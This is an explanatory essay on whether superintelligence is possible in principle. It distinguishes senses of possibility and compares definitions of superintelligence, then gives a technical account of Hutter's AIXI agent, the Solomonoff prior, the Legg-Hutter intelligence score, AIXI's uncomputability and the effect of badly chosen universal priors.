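# Is Superintelligence Possible in Principle? AIXI, Existence Arguments and What They Mean for AI Risk

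## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is possible?

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often start by claiming that it is "possible in principle". Some support the claim with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal decision-maker. Others point to the human brain, the laws of physics or existing machines. A few critics have tried to prove that no machine could match human ability.

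The arguments that superintelligence is possible are existence proofs, which show that at least one thing of a given kind exists, but not necessarily how to get one. In *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Someone who has a fingerprint knows that some text produced it, but may have no workable way of finding that text.

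### Grades of possibility

"Possible" has many senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what is impossible, each true for a different reason. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Speakers switch between these senses easily. In an example from the same entry, Caesar correctly says that he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra agrees and adds, also correctly, that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her.

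"Philosophically possible" has no fixed technical meaning, so it can stand for almost any of these senses. Six grades cover most of what people mean when they apply it to superintelligence:

- *Logically possible*: the description contains no contradiction. A spaceship that outruns light passes this test, and a married bachelor fails it.
- *Mathematically defined*: someone has described the thing so exactly that no room for interpretation remains. An example is the rule that sorts all computer programs into those that eventually stop and those that run for ever.
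- *Computable*: a program that finishes can produce it. One computable number is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 4, although it has more digits than the universe has particles.
- *Physically possible*: the laws of nature allow it to exist in our universe. The exact motion of the water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes qualifies, because it has just happened.
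- *Feasible*: some agents could bring it about on purpose, with knowledge and resources they could acquire. A trip from London to New York in under an hour probably belongs here, since a spacecraft in orbit covers that distance in less.
- *Practical*: people can have it with available methods, at a cost and in a time that someone would accept. The ordinary flight from London to New York is practical.

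The huge number comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) and the waterfall from AI Impacts.

Something that is possible in one sense on the list is also possible in some of the earlier senses, but not always in all of them. Anything practical is feasible, anything feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is free of contradiction. Anything computable has an exact definition, because the program itself is one. But cats are physically possible, and nobody has defined a cat mathematically. An exact-sounding phrase such as "the largest prime number" may also describe nothing, so a definition establishes possibility only once someone has shown that an object satisfies it.

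Linking computation to physics requires a further assumption, the physical Church-Turing thesis. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, states it as the claim that a physical system can calculate a function if and only if a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can. He argues that if quantum mechanics underlies everything, a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Nobody has proved the thesis, and new discoveries in physics could in principle overturn it. If it holds, no physical system can calculate what no program can, and that includes AIXI, which has an exact definition but is not computable. The thesis also implies that a physical system can calculate anything a Turing machine can, but real computers have finite memory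 and time. The number in the list, for example, is computable even though the universe has no room to write it down.

Moving from a weaker grade to a stronger one therefore always takes a separate argument, and people most often skip that argument when moving from physical possibility to feasibility. AI Impacts uses Niagara Falls to show how this step can fail. The water did move in a particular way, but people may never be able to make it move that way again. Nobody can turn "what the falls did ten minutes ago" into a usable specification, and even with one, nobody could place the water precisely enough to stop it drifting off course. AI Impacts judges that neither obstacle applies to superhuman AI, and so treats physical possibility as strong evidence of feasibility. That judgement seems reasonable, but it is about engineering and does not follow from physics alone, since people create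 human brains all the time without knowing how to design one.

Even if superintelligence is feasible, it will not necessarily be built. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that if the runaway growth of machine intelligence can happen, it will, because a government that forbids a useful advance only makes sure that somebody else gets it first. His prediction therefore depends on what governments and companies choose to do, as well as on what is technically possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) was more careful in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He wrote that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and that even then they do not give a date.

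Loose wording hides these steps even in technical work. Fox asks when it is "logically possible" to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral, or safely contained, but his theorems concern computability, that is, whether any program could decide this. An oracle that simply knew the answer would still be logically possible. "Feasible" also has a second meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a feasibly decidable problem is one that an efficient algorithm can solve in practice, which is close to what the list above calls practical.

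Epistemic possibility is a further sense, separate from all six grades. A thing is epistemically possible when nothing we know rules it out, so calling it possible in this sense describes our knowledge rather than the thing. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries, a mathematician could correctly have said that it might or might not stop. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which means the program could never have stopped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* adds that epistemic possibility, unlike logical and physical possibility, varies between people and over time, and that facts about what is epistemically possible yield no conclusions about what is logically or physically possible.

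Much of the writing on superintelligence is about epistemic possibility, meaning what our current knowledge does not rule out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, says that nobody can rule out a continued acceleration of AI progress. AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. Both statements are sensible, but the less people know, the more things are epistemically possible for them. Someone who knows no physics cannot rule out a perpetual-motion machine. The lack of a proof that superintelligence is impossible therefore does not prove that it is possible. AI Impacts does not treat it as proof, and also gives positive reasons, such as the tight limits on energy and head size under which human brains evolved.

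Philosophers may notice that the list omits metaphysical possibility, which concerns how things could really have been. Saul Kripke's work illustrates how this differs from logical possibility. Gold has atomic number 79, and on Kripke's view nothing with another atomic number could have been gold, however similar it looked. Yet thought alone can't find a contradiction in "gold with atomic number 78", and it took chemistry to rule it out. So a coherent-sounding description of a superintelligence is very weak evidence that one could exist.

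### What would count as a superintelligence?

Whether superintelligence is possible also depends on how we define it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) rightly criticizes writers for using "superintelligence", "ultraintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably. The working definition, far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how much better.

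The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in the 1960s of a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost every field, from scientific creativity to social skills. His 2014 definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, requires a system to greatly exceed "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording doesn't mention the best human brains, so it no longer specifies which humans the system must exceed.

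The definition needs the words "virtually all" because no machine could beat people at literally everything. A person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, can always force a draw. In *Superintelligent*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore requires a system to be, in every cognitive domain, either far better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

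Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

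Limiting the experts to the tools of 2010 keeps the human standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and at the extreme they could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it. The thresholds are still rough. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, with the Legg-Hutter score (an agent's average performance over all computable tasks) as the idealised scale. On a continuum, the exact position of a threshold matters less than the distance between two thresholds.

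This bar is higher than Bostrom's. A single system that outdid every individual scientist, negotiator and novelist, but could not match a whole research field, would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's 1998 definition but not an ASI under Genewein and colleagues'. They grant that a system only at expert level in every field would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, since no human is an expert in everything, and they place it between their two thresholds. AI Impacts sets a lower bar than either. Its "superhuman AI" is a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some.

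An argument can therefore succeed for one definition but not for another. Suppose someone shows that a machine could do any job as well as the best human at that job, and a few jobs much better. That would fully meet AI Impacts' standard, but it would not settle how the machine compares with ten thousand experts.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ in how they treat organisations. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than one brain. You cannot, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues use large organisations as the benchmark that an ASI must beat, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies of one program running in parallel. Anyone who cites human institutions as proof that superhuman intelligence already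 exists needs to say which definition they are using.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways to be better than a human at thinking, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

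The first two look comparatively easy once a program with human-level ability exists, because a faster computer runs it faster and copying it is trivial. Genewein and colleagues stress that a copy can include the program's memory as well as its code, so one trained specialist can become a thousand. A biological brain can't be sped up or copied in this way. This argument assumes that the human-level program exists and doesn't show that one is possible.

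In theory, speed and numbers could take a system far enough towards the ASI threshold to match 20,000 experts working for ten years. Those experts would do 200,000 years of work in total. If a program works at expert level and a hundred times as fast as a person, 2,000 copies of it could do the same amount of work in one year. The system would not need any ideas that a human expert could not have had.

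In practice the sum is an overestimate, because the work has to divide into parts that copies can do in parallel, and the copies have to spend time keeping one another informed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example that someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one. Speed also has limits. Thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment on a living organism or an economy when no simulation is accurate enough to replace it.

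Quality is the contested part. Vinge called a merely faster mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it captured what mattered. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would gain even one human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He admitted that he could not say precisely what "strong superhumanity" would be like, and there is still no agreement on what it would mean to think ten times as well, though the meaning of thinking ten times as fast is clear.

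Bostrom thinks the difference matters less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the others. Vinge's dog example is a direct reason to doubt this. If some insights are beyond a kind of mind at any speed, a fast human-level mind could build a higher-quality one only if knowing how to do so isn't one of those insights. Someone who accepts that superintelligence is possible because computers are fast and digital minds would be easy to copy has accepted only the easier part of the claim, which leaves out minds of higher quality.

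### Programs and agents

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without understanding them. In 1936 Alan Turing made this idea precise by defining an abstract machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and it reads one symbol at a time from a tape that never runs out. At each step, a table of rules determines from the current state and symbol what to write, which state to enter and whether to move along the tape. Other mathematicians' quite different definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

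Turing also showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can run the program of any other. This is why a single laptop can play chess and file a tax return. Each step is so simple that a clerk could carry it out with pencil and paper. Given unlimited time and paper, a person could therefore run any program, including a superintelligent one, without understanding it. So when Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as doing what humans cannot, "cannot" has to mean "cannot in practice".

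A problem is computable if some program finishes with the correct answer in every case. Some precisely stated problems are not computable. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program eventually stops. If a program D could do this, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses D to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. The contrary program runs for ever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist, however much memory or speed a computer has.

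The remaining terms come from the study of decision-making. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Genewein and colleagues describe this interaction as a cycle in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation may reveal only part of what is going on. The reward is a number that measures how well things are going. For a chess program, the actions are moves, the observations are board positions, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

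A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given everything that has happened so far. Some policies can be stated in a few words, such as "always copy the opponent's last move". Others can be defined exactly even though no program can carry them out. For example, a game could present every possible program in turn, each with its own text as input, and award one point for correctly judging whether the program stops on that input. The best policy is to judge correctly every time. A program that followed this policy would solve a form of the halting problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so no computer can play the game perfectly.

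## How does AIXI work, and what has been proved about it?

At every step, AIXI considers all the computable worlds that fit its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action that leads to the most reward on average across them. Marcus Hutter proposed the agent in 2000 by combining two older theories. Decision theory works out the best action for an agent that knows the relevant probabilities. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts data from an unknown source. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses Solomonoff's predictor in place of the true probabilities that decision theory needs.

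### Actions and percepts

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which together form a percept. The history consists of all the actions and percepts so far, and both the agent's next action and the environment's response can depend on all of it. Textbook reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Hutter's framework doesn't make this assumption, so the environment can include, for example, a poker opponent who remembers a bluff from ten hands ago.

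Hutter assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, that rewards lie between zero and some maximum, and that rewards stop counting after a last cycle. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can by then. Its behavior depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If the only reward in a chess game comes at the end, an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to prefer one move to another for most of the game. An agent that looks further ahead than the length of a game will try to win.

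In this framework, an environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts. If the agent knew which program it faced, it could in principle simulate every course of action and pick the best. Hutter remarks that the problem is then trivial. AIXI is meant for the case where the agent knows only that some program is producing its percepts.

### The Solomonoff prior

The agent needs to weight the possible programs before it has any evidence. Solomonoff's proposal amounts to letting a universal Turing machine read its program from fair coin flips. Programs are coded so that none is the beginning of a longer one. The chance that the flips spell out a particular n-bit program is then 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

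Every program gets some weight, however long it is. Hutter connects this with Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts. Short programs get most of the weight, which is a precise version of Occam's razor. When the task is only to predict a sequence, the Solomonoff prior gives a string x the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal Turing machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and x* stands for any output that begins with x. The formula adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x). AIXI uses the same weights for programs that read actions and write percepts.

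The prior also covers random environments, although each program is deterministic. For example, programs of the form "print these bits", each followed by a different string of a given length, together give every string equal weight, just as a fair coin would. Some programs stop writing, or run forever without writing anything more. The probabilities of the possible next symbols can therefore add up to less than 1, as if the world might end. This later caused trouble for AIXI's definition.

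The agent learns by discarding every program that would have produced a different percept from the one it receives. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. For deterministic hypotheses, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The choice of universal machine matters more than it may seem, because it determines how long each program is and therefore how much weight it starts with.

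### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle that counts.
- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward in cycle $k$. Everything before cycle $k$ has already happened, and everything from cycle $k$ on is hypothetical.
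- $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ means that the universal machine $U$, running $q$ on these actions, writes exactly these percepts.
- $\sum$ means "add up over all cases", $\max$ means "take the highest value", and $\arg\max$ means "take the action that gives the highest value".

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a particular complete series of percepts, past and future. Programs that contradict the past can't produce any such series, so the sum leaves them out. The square bracket holds the total reward the agent would receive from now until the end if that future came about. Multiplying the two and adding up over possible percepts gives an average reward, weighted by how likely each future is.

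The maximising and the averaging alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can make each action depend on the percepts before it. A true average would also divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, but this would not change which action is best.

At least one policy satisfies this definition. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, there are only finitely many distinct policies, so at least one has the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that a best policy also exists for an agent with an endless future, as long as later rewards are discounted enough to keep the total finite. If several policies tie, any of them qualifies as AIXI. So the idea of an agent that does as well as possible, on this average, across all computable worlds involves no contradiction.

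### An example with three environments

Suppose that only three programs, A, B and C, are possible, with lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by the total, 13/32, gives probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The agent can take action L, which gives a reward of 0.5 in every environment, or action R, which gives 0 in A and 1 in B and C.

With one step left, the agent picks L, which is worth 0.5. R is worth about 0.38, because it gives a reward only if the environment is B or C, which has probability 5/13.

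With two steps left, the agent can use what it learns in the first step. If it starts with L, it receives 0.5 whichever program is running, so it learns nothing and picks L again, for a total of 1. If it starts with R, there are two cases. With probability 8/13 the reward is 0, which eliminates B and C, and the agent then switches to L for a total of 0.5. With probability 5/13 the reward is 1, which eliminates A, and the agent then repeats R for a total of 2. The average is

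$$\tfrac{8}{13}\times 0.5+\tfrac{5}{13}\times 2=\tfrac{14}{13}\approx 1.08$$

This is more than 1, so the agent tries R. The table gives the total reward of three policies over the two steps.

| Policy | In A | In B | In C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always R | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10/13 |
| R first, then R again if it paid and L if it did not | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 14/13 |

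The agent tries R, which looks worse for the next step, because the result may improve the step after. It needs no separate instruction to explore. Designers often add a novelty bonus to make learning programs explore, but such a program may keep seeking novelty that doesn't help it. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops when it is sure enough of its environment. In the example, it is sure enough after one try. It still can't tell B from C, but R is the best action in both, so telling them apart wouldn't change what it does.

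Information is worth more to an agent that can use it for longer. With three steps left, starting with R is worth 23/13, or about 1.77, and starting with L is worth at most about 1.58.

The agent's choice depends just as much on the weights. If A's program were 1 bit long instead of 2, A's probability would rise to 16/21. With two steps left, starting with R would then be worth only about 0.86, so the agent would stay with L and never find out what reward R gives.

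### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter turned the same kind of average into a measure of intelligence. Their definition in words, which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, quotes, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

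The sum runs over all computable environments μ. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

If the three programs in the example were the only environments, the last column of the table would be this score, up to a constant factor. The adaptive policy scores highest there because the agent chose the policy with the highest weighted average. Likewise, in the full case, the score is a weighted sum of expected rewards, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximizes that sum, so no policy can score higher. However, the one-line formula includes every program for an environment, while the score includes only the shortest, so their weights can differ by a constant factor.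 Strictly speaking, the top scorer is the version of AIXI that uses the score's own weights.

AIXI therefore ranks first because its definition matches the score's, and this result is informative only to the extent that the score measures intelligence well. Hutter acknowledged this in 2003. He had defined a similar ranking with AIXI at the top, and wrote that he believed it was reliable but that a proof was missing.

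The score also makes no reference to human beings. Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the far end of their scale, above any artificial superintelligence. But AIXI is a way of learning that starts with no knowledge of our world. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and concluded that it would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison is between AIXI and a whole method of training a model, with the same data for both. A specialised model may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually overtake it as the tests cover more of the computable tasks.

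### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest results concern prediction alone, where the agent's guesses have no effect on what happens next. Suppose that a sequence of 0s and 1s comes from some computable probability distribution μ, which the predictor doesn't know. Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

apart from a fixed constant. Here $\xi_t$ is the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to a 0 at step t, $\mu_t$ is the true probability, and $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the average over the sequences that μ can produce. The sum on the left runs over an infinite future, yet the right-hand side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

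If the shortest description of μ takes 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 35. An error of more than 0.1 in the probability adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is below 3,500, however long the sequence. Hutter proved a similar bound for the loss from wrong predictions. Suppose that someone who knows μ would make a million mistakes over some stretch of a sequence. If μ again takes 100 bits to describe, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 17,000 more, an increase of less than 2 per cent. These bounds hold for any computable source, and they justify Hutter's statement that the theory solves sequence prediction if one ignores the computation required.

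No guarantee this strong holds for an agent whose actions affect the outcome. Hutter shows why with an environment that rewards only one secret output, like a safe with a combination. If the secret has 20 bits, there are about a million possibilities. Whatever order an agent tries them in, some secret comes last, so in the worst case the agent fails about a million times. By comparison, the squared errors of a predictor facing an equally complex source add up to about 7. No agent without inside information could do better than AIXI in this worst case.

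AIXI's own guarantees are more limited. One is that no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, which is why AIXI is the top scorer. This holds under Hutter's assumptions of finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite horizon. The guarantee covers only the average, so another agent can do better in a particular environment. In environment A of the example, an agent that always chose L would collect twice as much as AIXI.

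Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, since every environment has some weight, but AIXI already has the highest average. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a very weak one, because Leike proved that when the class contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever.

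A third result is about learning to act well. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward per cycle approaches, in the long run, the average it could have had by knowing the environment from the start. He proved that if one policy is self-optimising in every environment of a class, then so is the agent that applies AIXI's method to that class alone. Such a policy exists for several classes, including slot machines with unknown odds, repeated games, and environments with limited memory in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other.

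This theorem is impressive because it doesn't require anyone to know what the successful policy looks like. But it applies to variants of AIXI that consider only a restricted class of environments, which is why Hutter attributed the property to "a variant" in his 2012 summary. AIXI itself considers all computable environments, and no policy is self-optimising in all of those. Hutter's counterexample has two environments. In one, a first action of 1 leads to the maximum reward forever and a first action of 0 leads to no reward forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. Whichever action an agent takes first, it will get no reward forever in one of the two environments, and it doesn't know which one it is in.

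AIXI may not learn to make the right choices, either after such a disaster or in a world without one. If the environment is computable, its predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for those it avoids. In the example, the agent that stays with L receives 0.5 each time, as it expected, and learns nothing about R. Leike showed that agents of this type do not always learn to act optimally, because they may explore too little, although Hutter had expected in 2003 that AIXI would eventually learn every relevant problem.

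### Why no program can compute AIXI

To use the formula, one has to know which programs produce the percepts seen so far. Running the programs doesn't always settle this, because a program that has written nothing for a billion steps may be about to write the right percept or may be stuck forever. Telling these cases apart in general would require solving the halting problem.

That suggests AIXI's actions can't be computed but doesn't prove it, because there might be a way to find them without using the formula. Leike and Hutter rule this out with an argument like Turing's. Suppose that a program P outputs AIXI's action for any history. A programmer could then write an environment that runs P in every cycle and compares the result with what the agent does. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent acts as P would. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives the maximum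 reward in every later cycle.

Since P is a program, this environment is one too, so it has some weight w above zero in AIXI's prior. In this environment, AIXI never receives any reward, because P computes its actions and it therefore always acts as P would. Its predictions about the results of its own course of action become accurate, so the reward it expects from carrying on falls towards zero and eventually below w. But the true environment is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so it still has a weight of at least w, and in it a different action would earn the maximum reward from then on. That action is therefore worth at least w, which is more than AIXI expects from the action it takes. This is impossible, because AIXI by definition takes the action with the highest expected reward. So P cannot exist, whichever universal machine one uses to measure program lengths.

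For any one finite lifetime, AIXI's policy is computable in the strict sense. If the lifetime is ten cycles, there are finitely many possible histories, so the policy is a finite table with one action for each history, and some program prints any finite table. Leike and Hutter's theorem is that no single program can take any lifetime as input and produce the right table. This is still an obstacle in practice, because the program that prints the ten-cycle table exists but there is no general method for finding it. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs involved and is a different agent from AIXI.

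### Is AIXI limit-computable?

Some uncomputable quantities are closer to computable than others. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. The halting problem is an example. We can guess that a program will run forever, start running it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while the program is running, there is no general way to tell whether the guess will change.

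*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains why this offers little when the quantity is a probability. At any finite stage, the current guess may be far from the true value, and we don't know whether it is too high or too low. For the paper's purposes, such a probability is as useless as one that is even harder to compute. The paper also mentions a milder view, that many respectable statistical methods reach their target only in the limit.

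When the lifetime is finite, the value of each of AIXI's actions is limit-computable, because the estimates settle down as one runs more programs for longer. The choice between actions may never settle, although Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI's actions are limit-computable through the one-line formula. Suppose that actions L and R are worth exactly the same. The estimate for L may keep moving slightly ahead of the estimate for R and then slightly behind it forever, even as both converge on the same number. Either action would be fine, but one can't confirm the tie by computing for longer, and the recommended action would keep switching.

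Leike and Hutter found a second problem in AIXI's original definition for an endless future. It counts rewards only in futures that never end, but some programs in the prior stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Under Leike and Hutter's replacement definition, which counts every reward received, the agent chooses the first.

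Their results depend on the definition used and on whether the agent must choose the very best action. They measure difficulty in levels. Limit-computable problems are those an ordinary computer could solve with an oracle for the halting problem. Problems one level up require an oracle for the halting problem of those oracle-assisted machines, and so on.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | An action within a small margin of the best |
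|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Endless future, original definition | At most two levels above; not limit-computable on some universal machines | At most one level above; not limit-computable on some universal machines |
| Endless future, corrected definition | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's paper states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, and Leike's thesis repeats the claim. The theorems support it only for the original definition with an endless future, and only on certain universal machines. For the other two versions, the proofs leave open whether the exact choice of action is limit-computable. Hutter's 2012 statement went further than the formula justifies, and the correction went somewhat too far the other way. A version of AIXI that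 accepts a small loss has been proved limit-computable, even with an endless future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes the result this way.

Accepting a small loss gives up very little, because the margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, but it doesn't make the agent computable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine whose prior gives a large weight to an environment that presents the agent with a program and offers two actions. The first gives half the maximum reward forever. The second gives the full reward forever if the program eventually stops, but otherwise the world ends at some point. On this machine, any agent that always comes within one ninth of the best possible value must correctly judge whether any given program stops, which no computer can do.

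## Is AIXI intelligent by every standard, or only by its own?

AIXI can serve as an existence proof of superintelligence only if it is intelligent in a sense that people care about. Hutter wrote that AIXI "could therefore be called the most intelligent agent" because it gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. But both AIXI and the score depend on the universal Turing machine used to measure program lengths. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices lead to terrible behavior in an agent that acts.

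### An agent that never tries the better action

Suppose that at every step an agent can take action L, which yields a reward of 0.5, or action R, which in fact yields 1. Its universal machine assigns a weight of 0.9 to a different world, where L also yields 0.5, but if the agent ever departs from L, the reward is 0 at that step and every later one. All other worlds, including the true one, share the remaining 0.1. For simplicity, L yields 0.5 in those too.

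With m steps left, always choosing L earns 0.5m. Trying R earns nothing in the world with weight 0.9 and at most m in the others, so it earns at most 0.1m on average. The agent therefore picks L and receives 0.5, as it would in every world under consideration, so the weights don't change and it picks L again at the next step. After a billion steps, the agent has earned half of what it could have and still gives a weight of 0.9 to the world where trying R earns nothing.

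A simple change to an ordinary universal machine produces one like this. The altered machine runs the punishing world unless its program begins with three 0s, in which case it skips them and runs the rest as usual. Fair coin flips give three 0s one time in eight, so the punishing world gets a weight of at least 7/8. Requiring four 0s raises this minimum to 15/16. The altered machine can still run every program, so it is universal, and the agent that uses it satisfies the definition of AIXI.

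Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. They proved that one exists for any rule of behavior that a program can follow, however foolish. In their construction, the punishing world produces the percepts an ordinary AIXI prior would predict as long as the agent obeys the rule, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first breach. The agent therefore can't find out whether it is in the punishing world without breaking the rule. It keeps obeying as long as it expects this to bring more reward than some threshold, which the machine's designer can set as low as they like. With a threshold of 0.1, the punishing world has a weight of about 0.91, almost the same as in the example.

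The theorem covers tasks at which AIXI should excel, such as predicting a sequence of bits. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI follows the rule and earns a third of the possible reward, while someone guessing by coin flips would earn half on average. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because once it has learned that the rule's next guess will be wrong, it has nothing to lose by guessing differently.

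Another of Leike and Hutter's machines gives AIXI no reason to prefer one action over another. For an agent that lives for m steps, this machine reads m random bits before the environment's program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, as a cipher would. Every series of actions then leads to the same probabilities of reward, so every policy is optimal and qualifies as AIXI.

### What this does to the rankings

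The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem. A dogmatic AIXI ranks first when the score uses AIXI's own machine, but it can score close to the minimum when the score uses a different one.

The test can be rigged as easily as the agent, by choosing the machine that sets the weights of the worlds. For any version of AIXI, we can define a world that gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action. If the machine gives this world a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does next. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it a score very close to the maximum.

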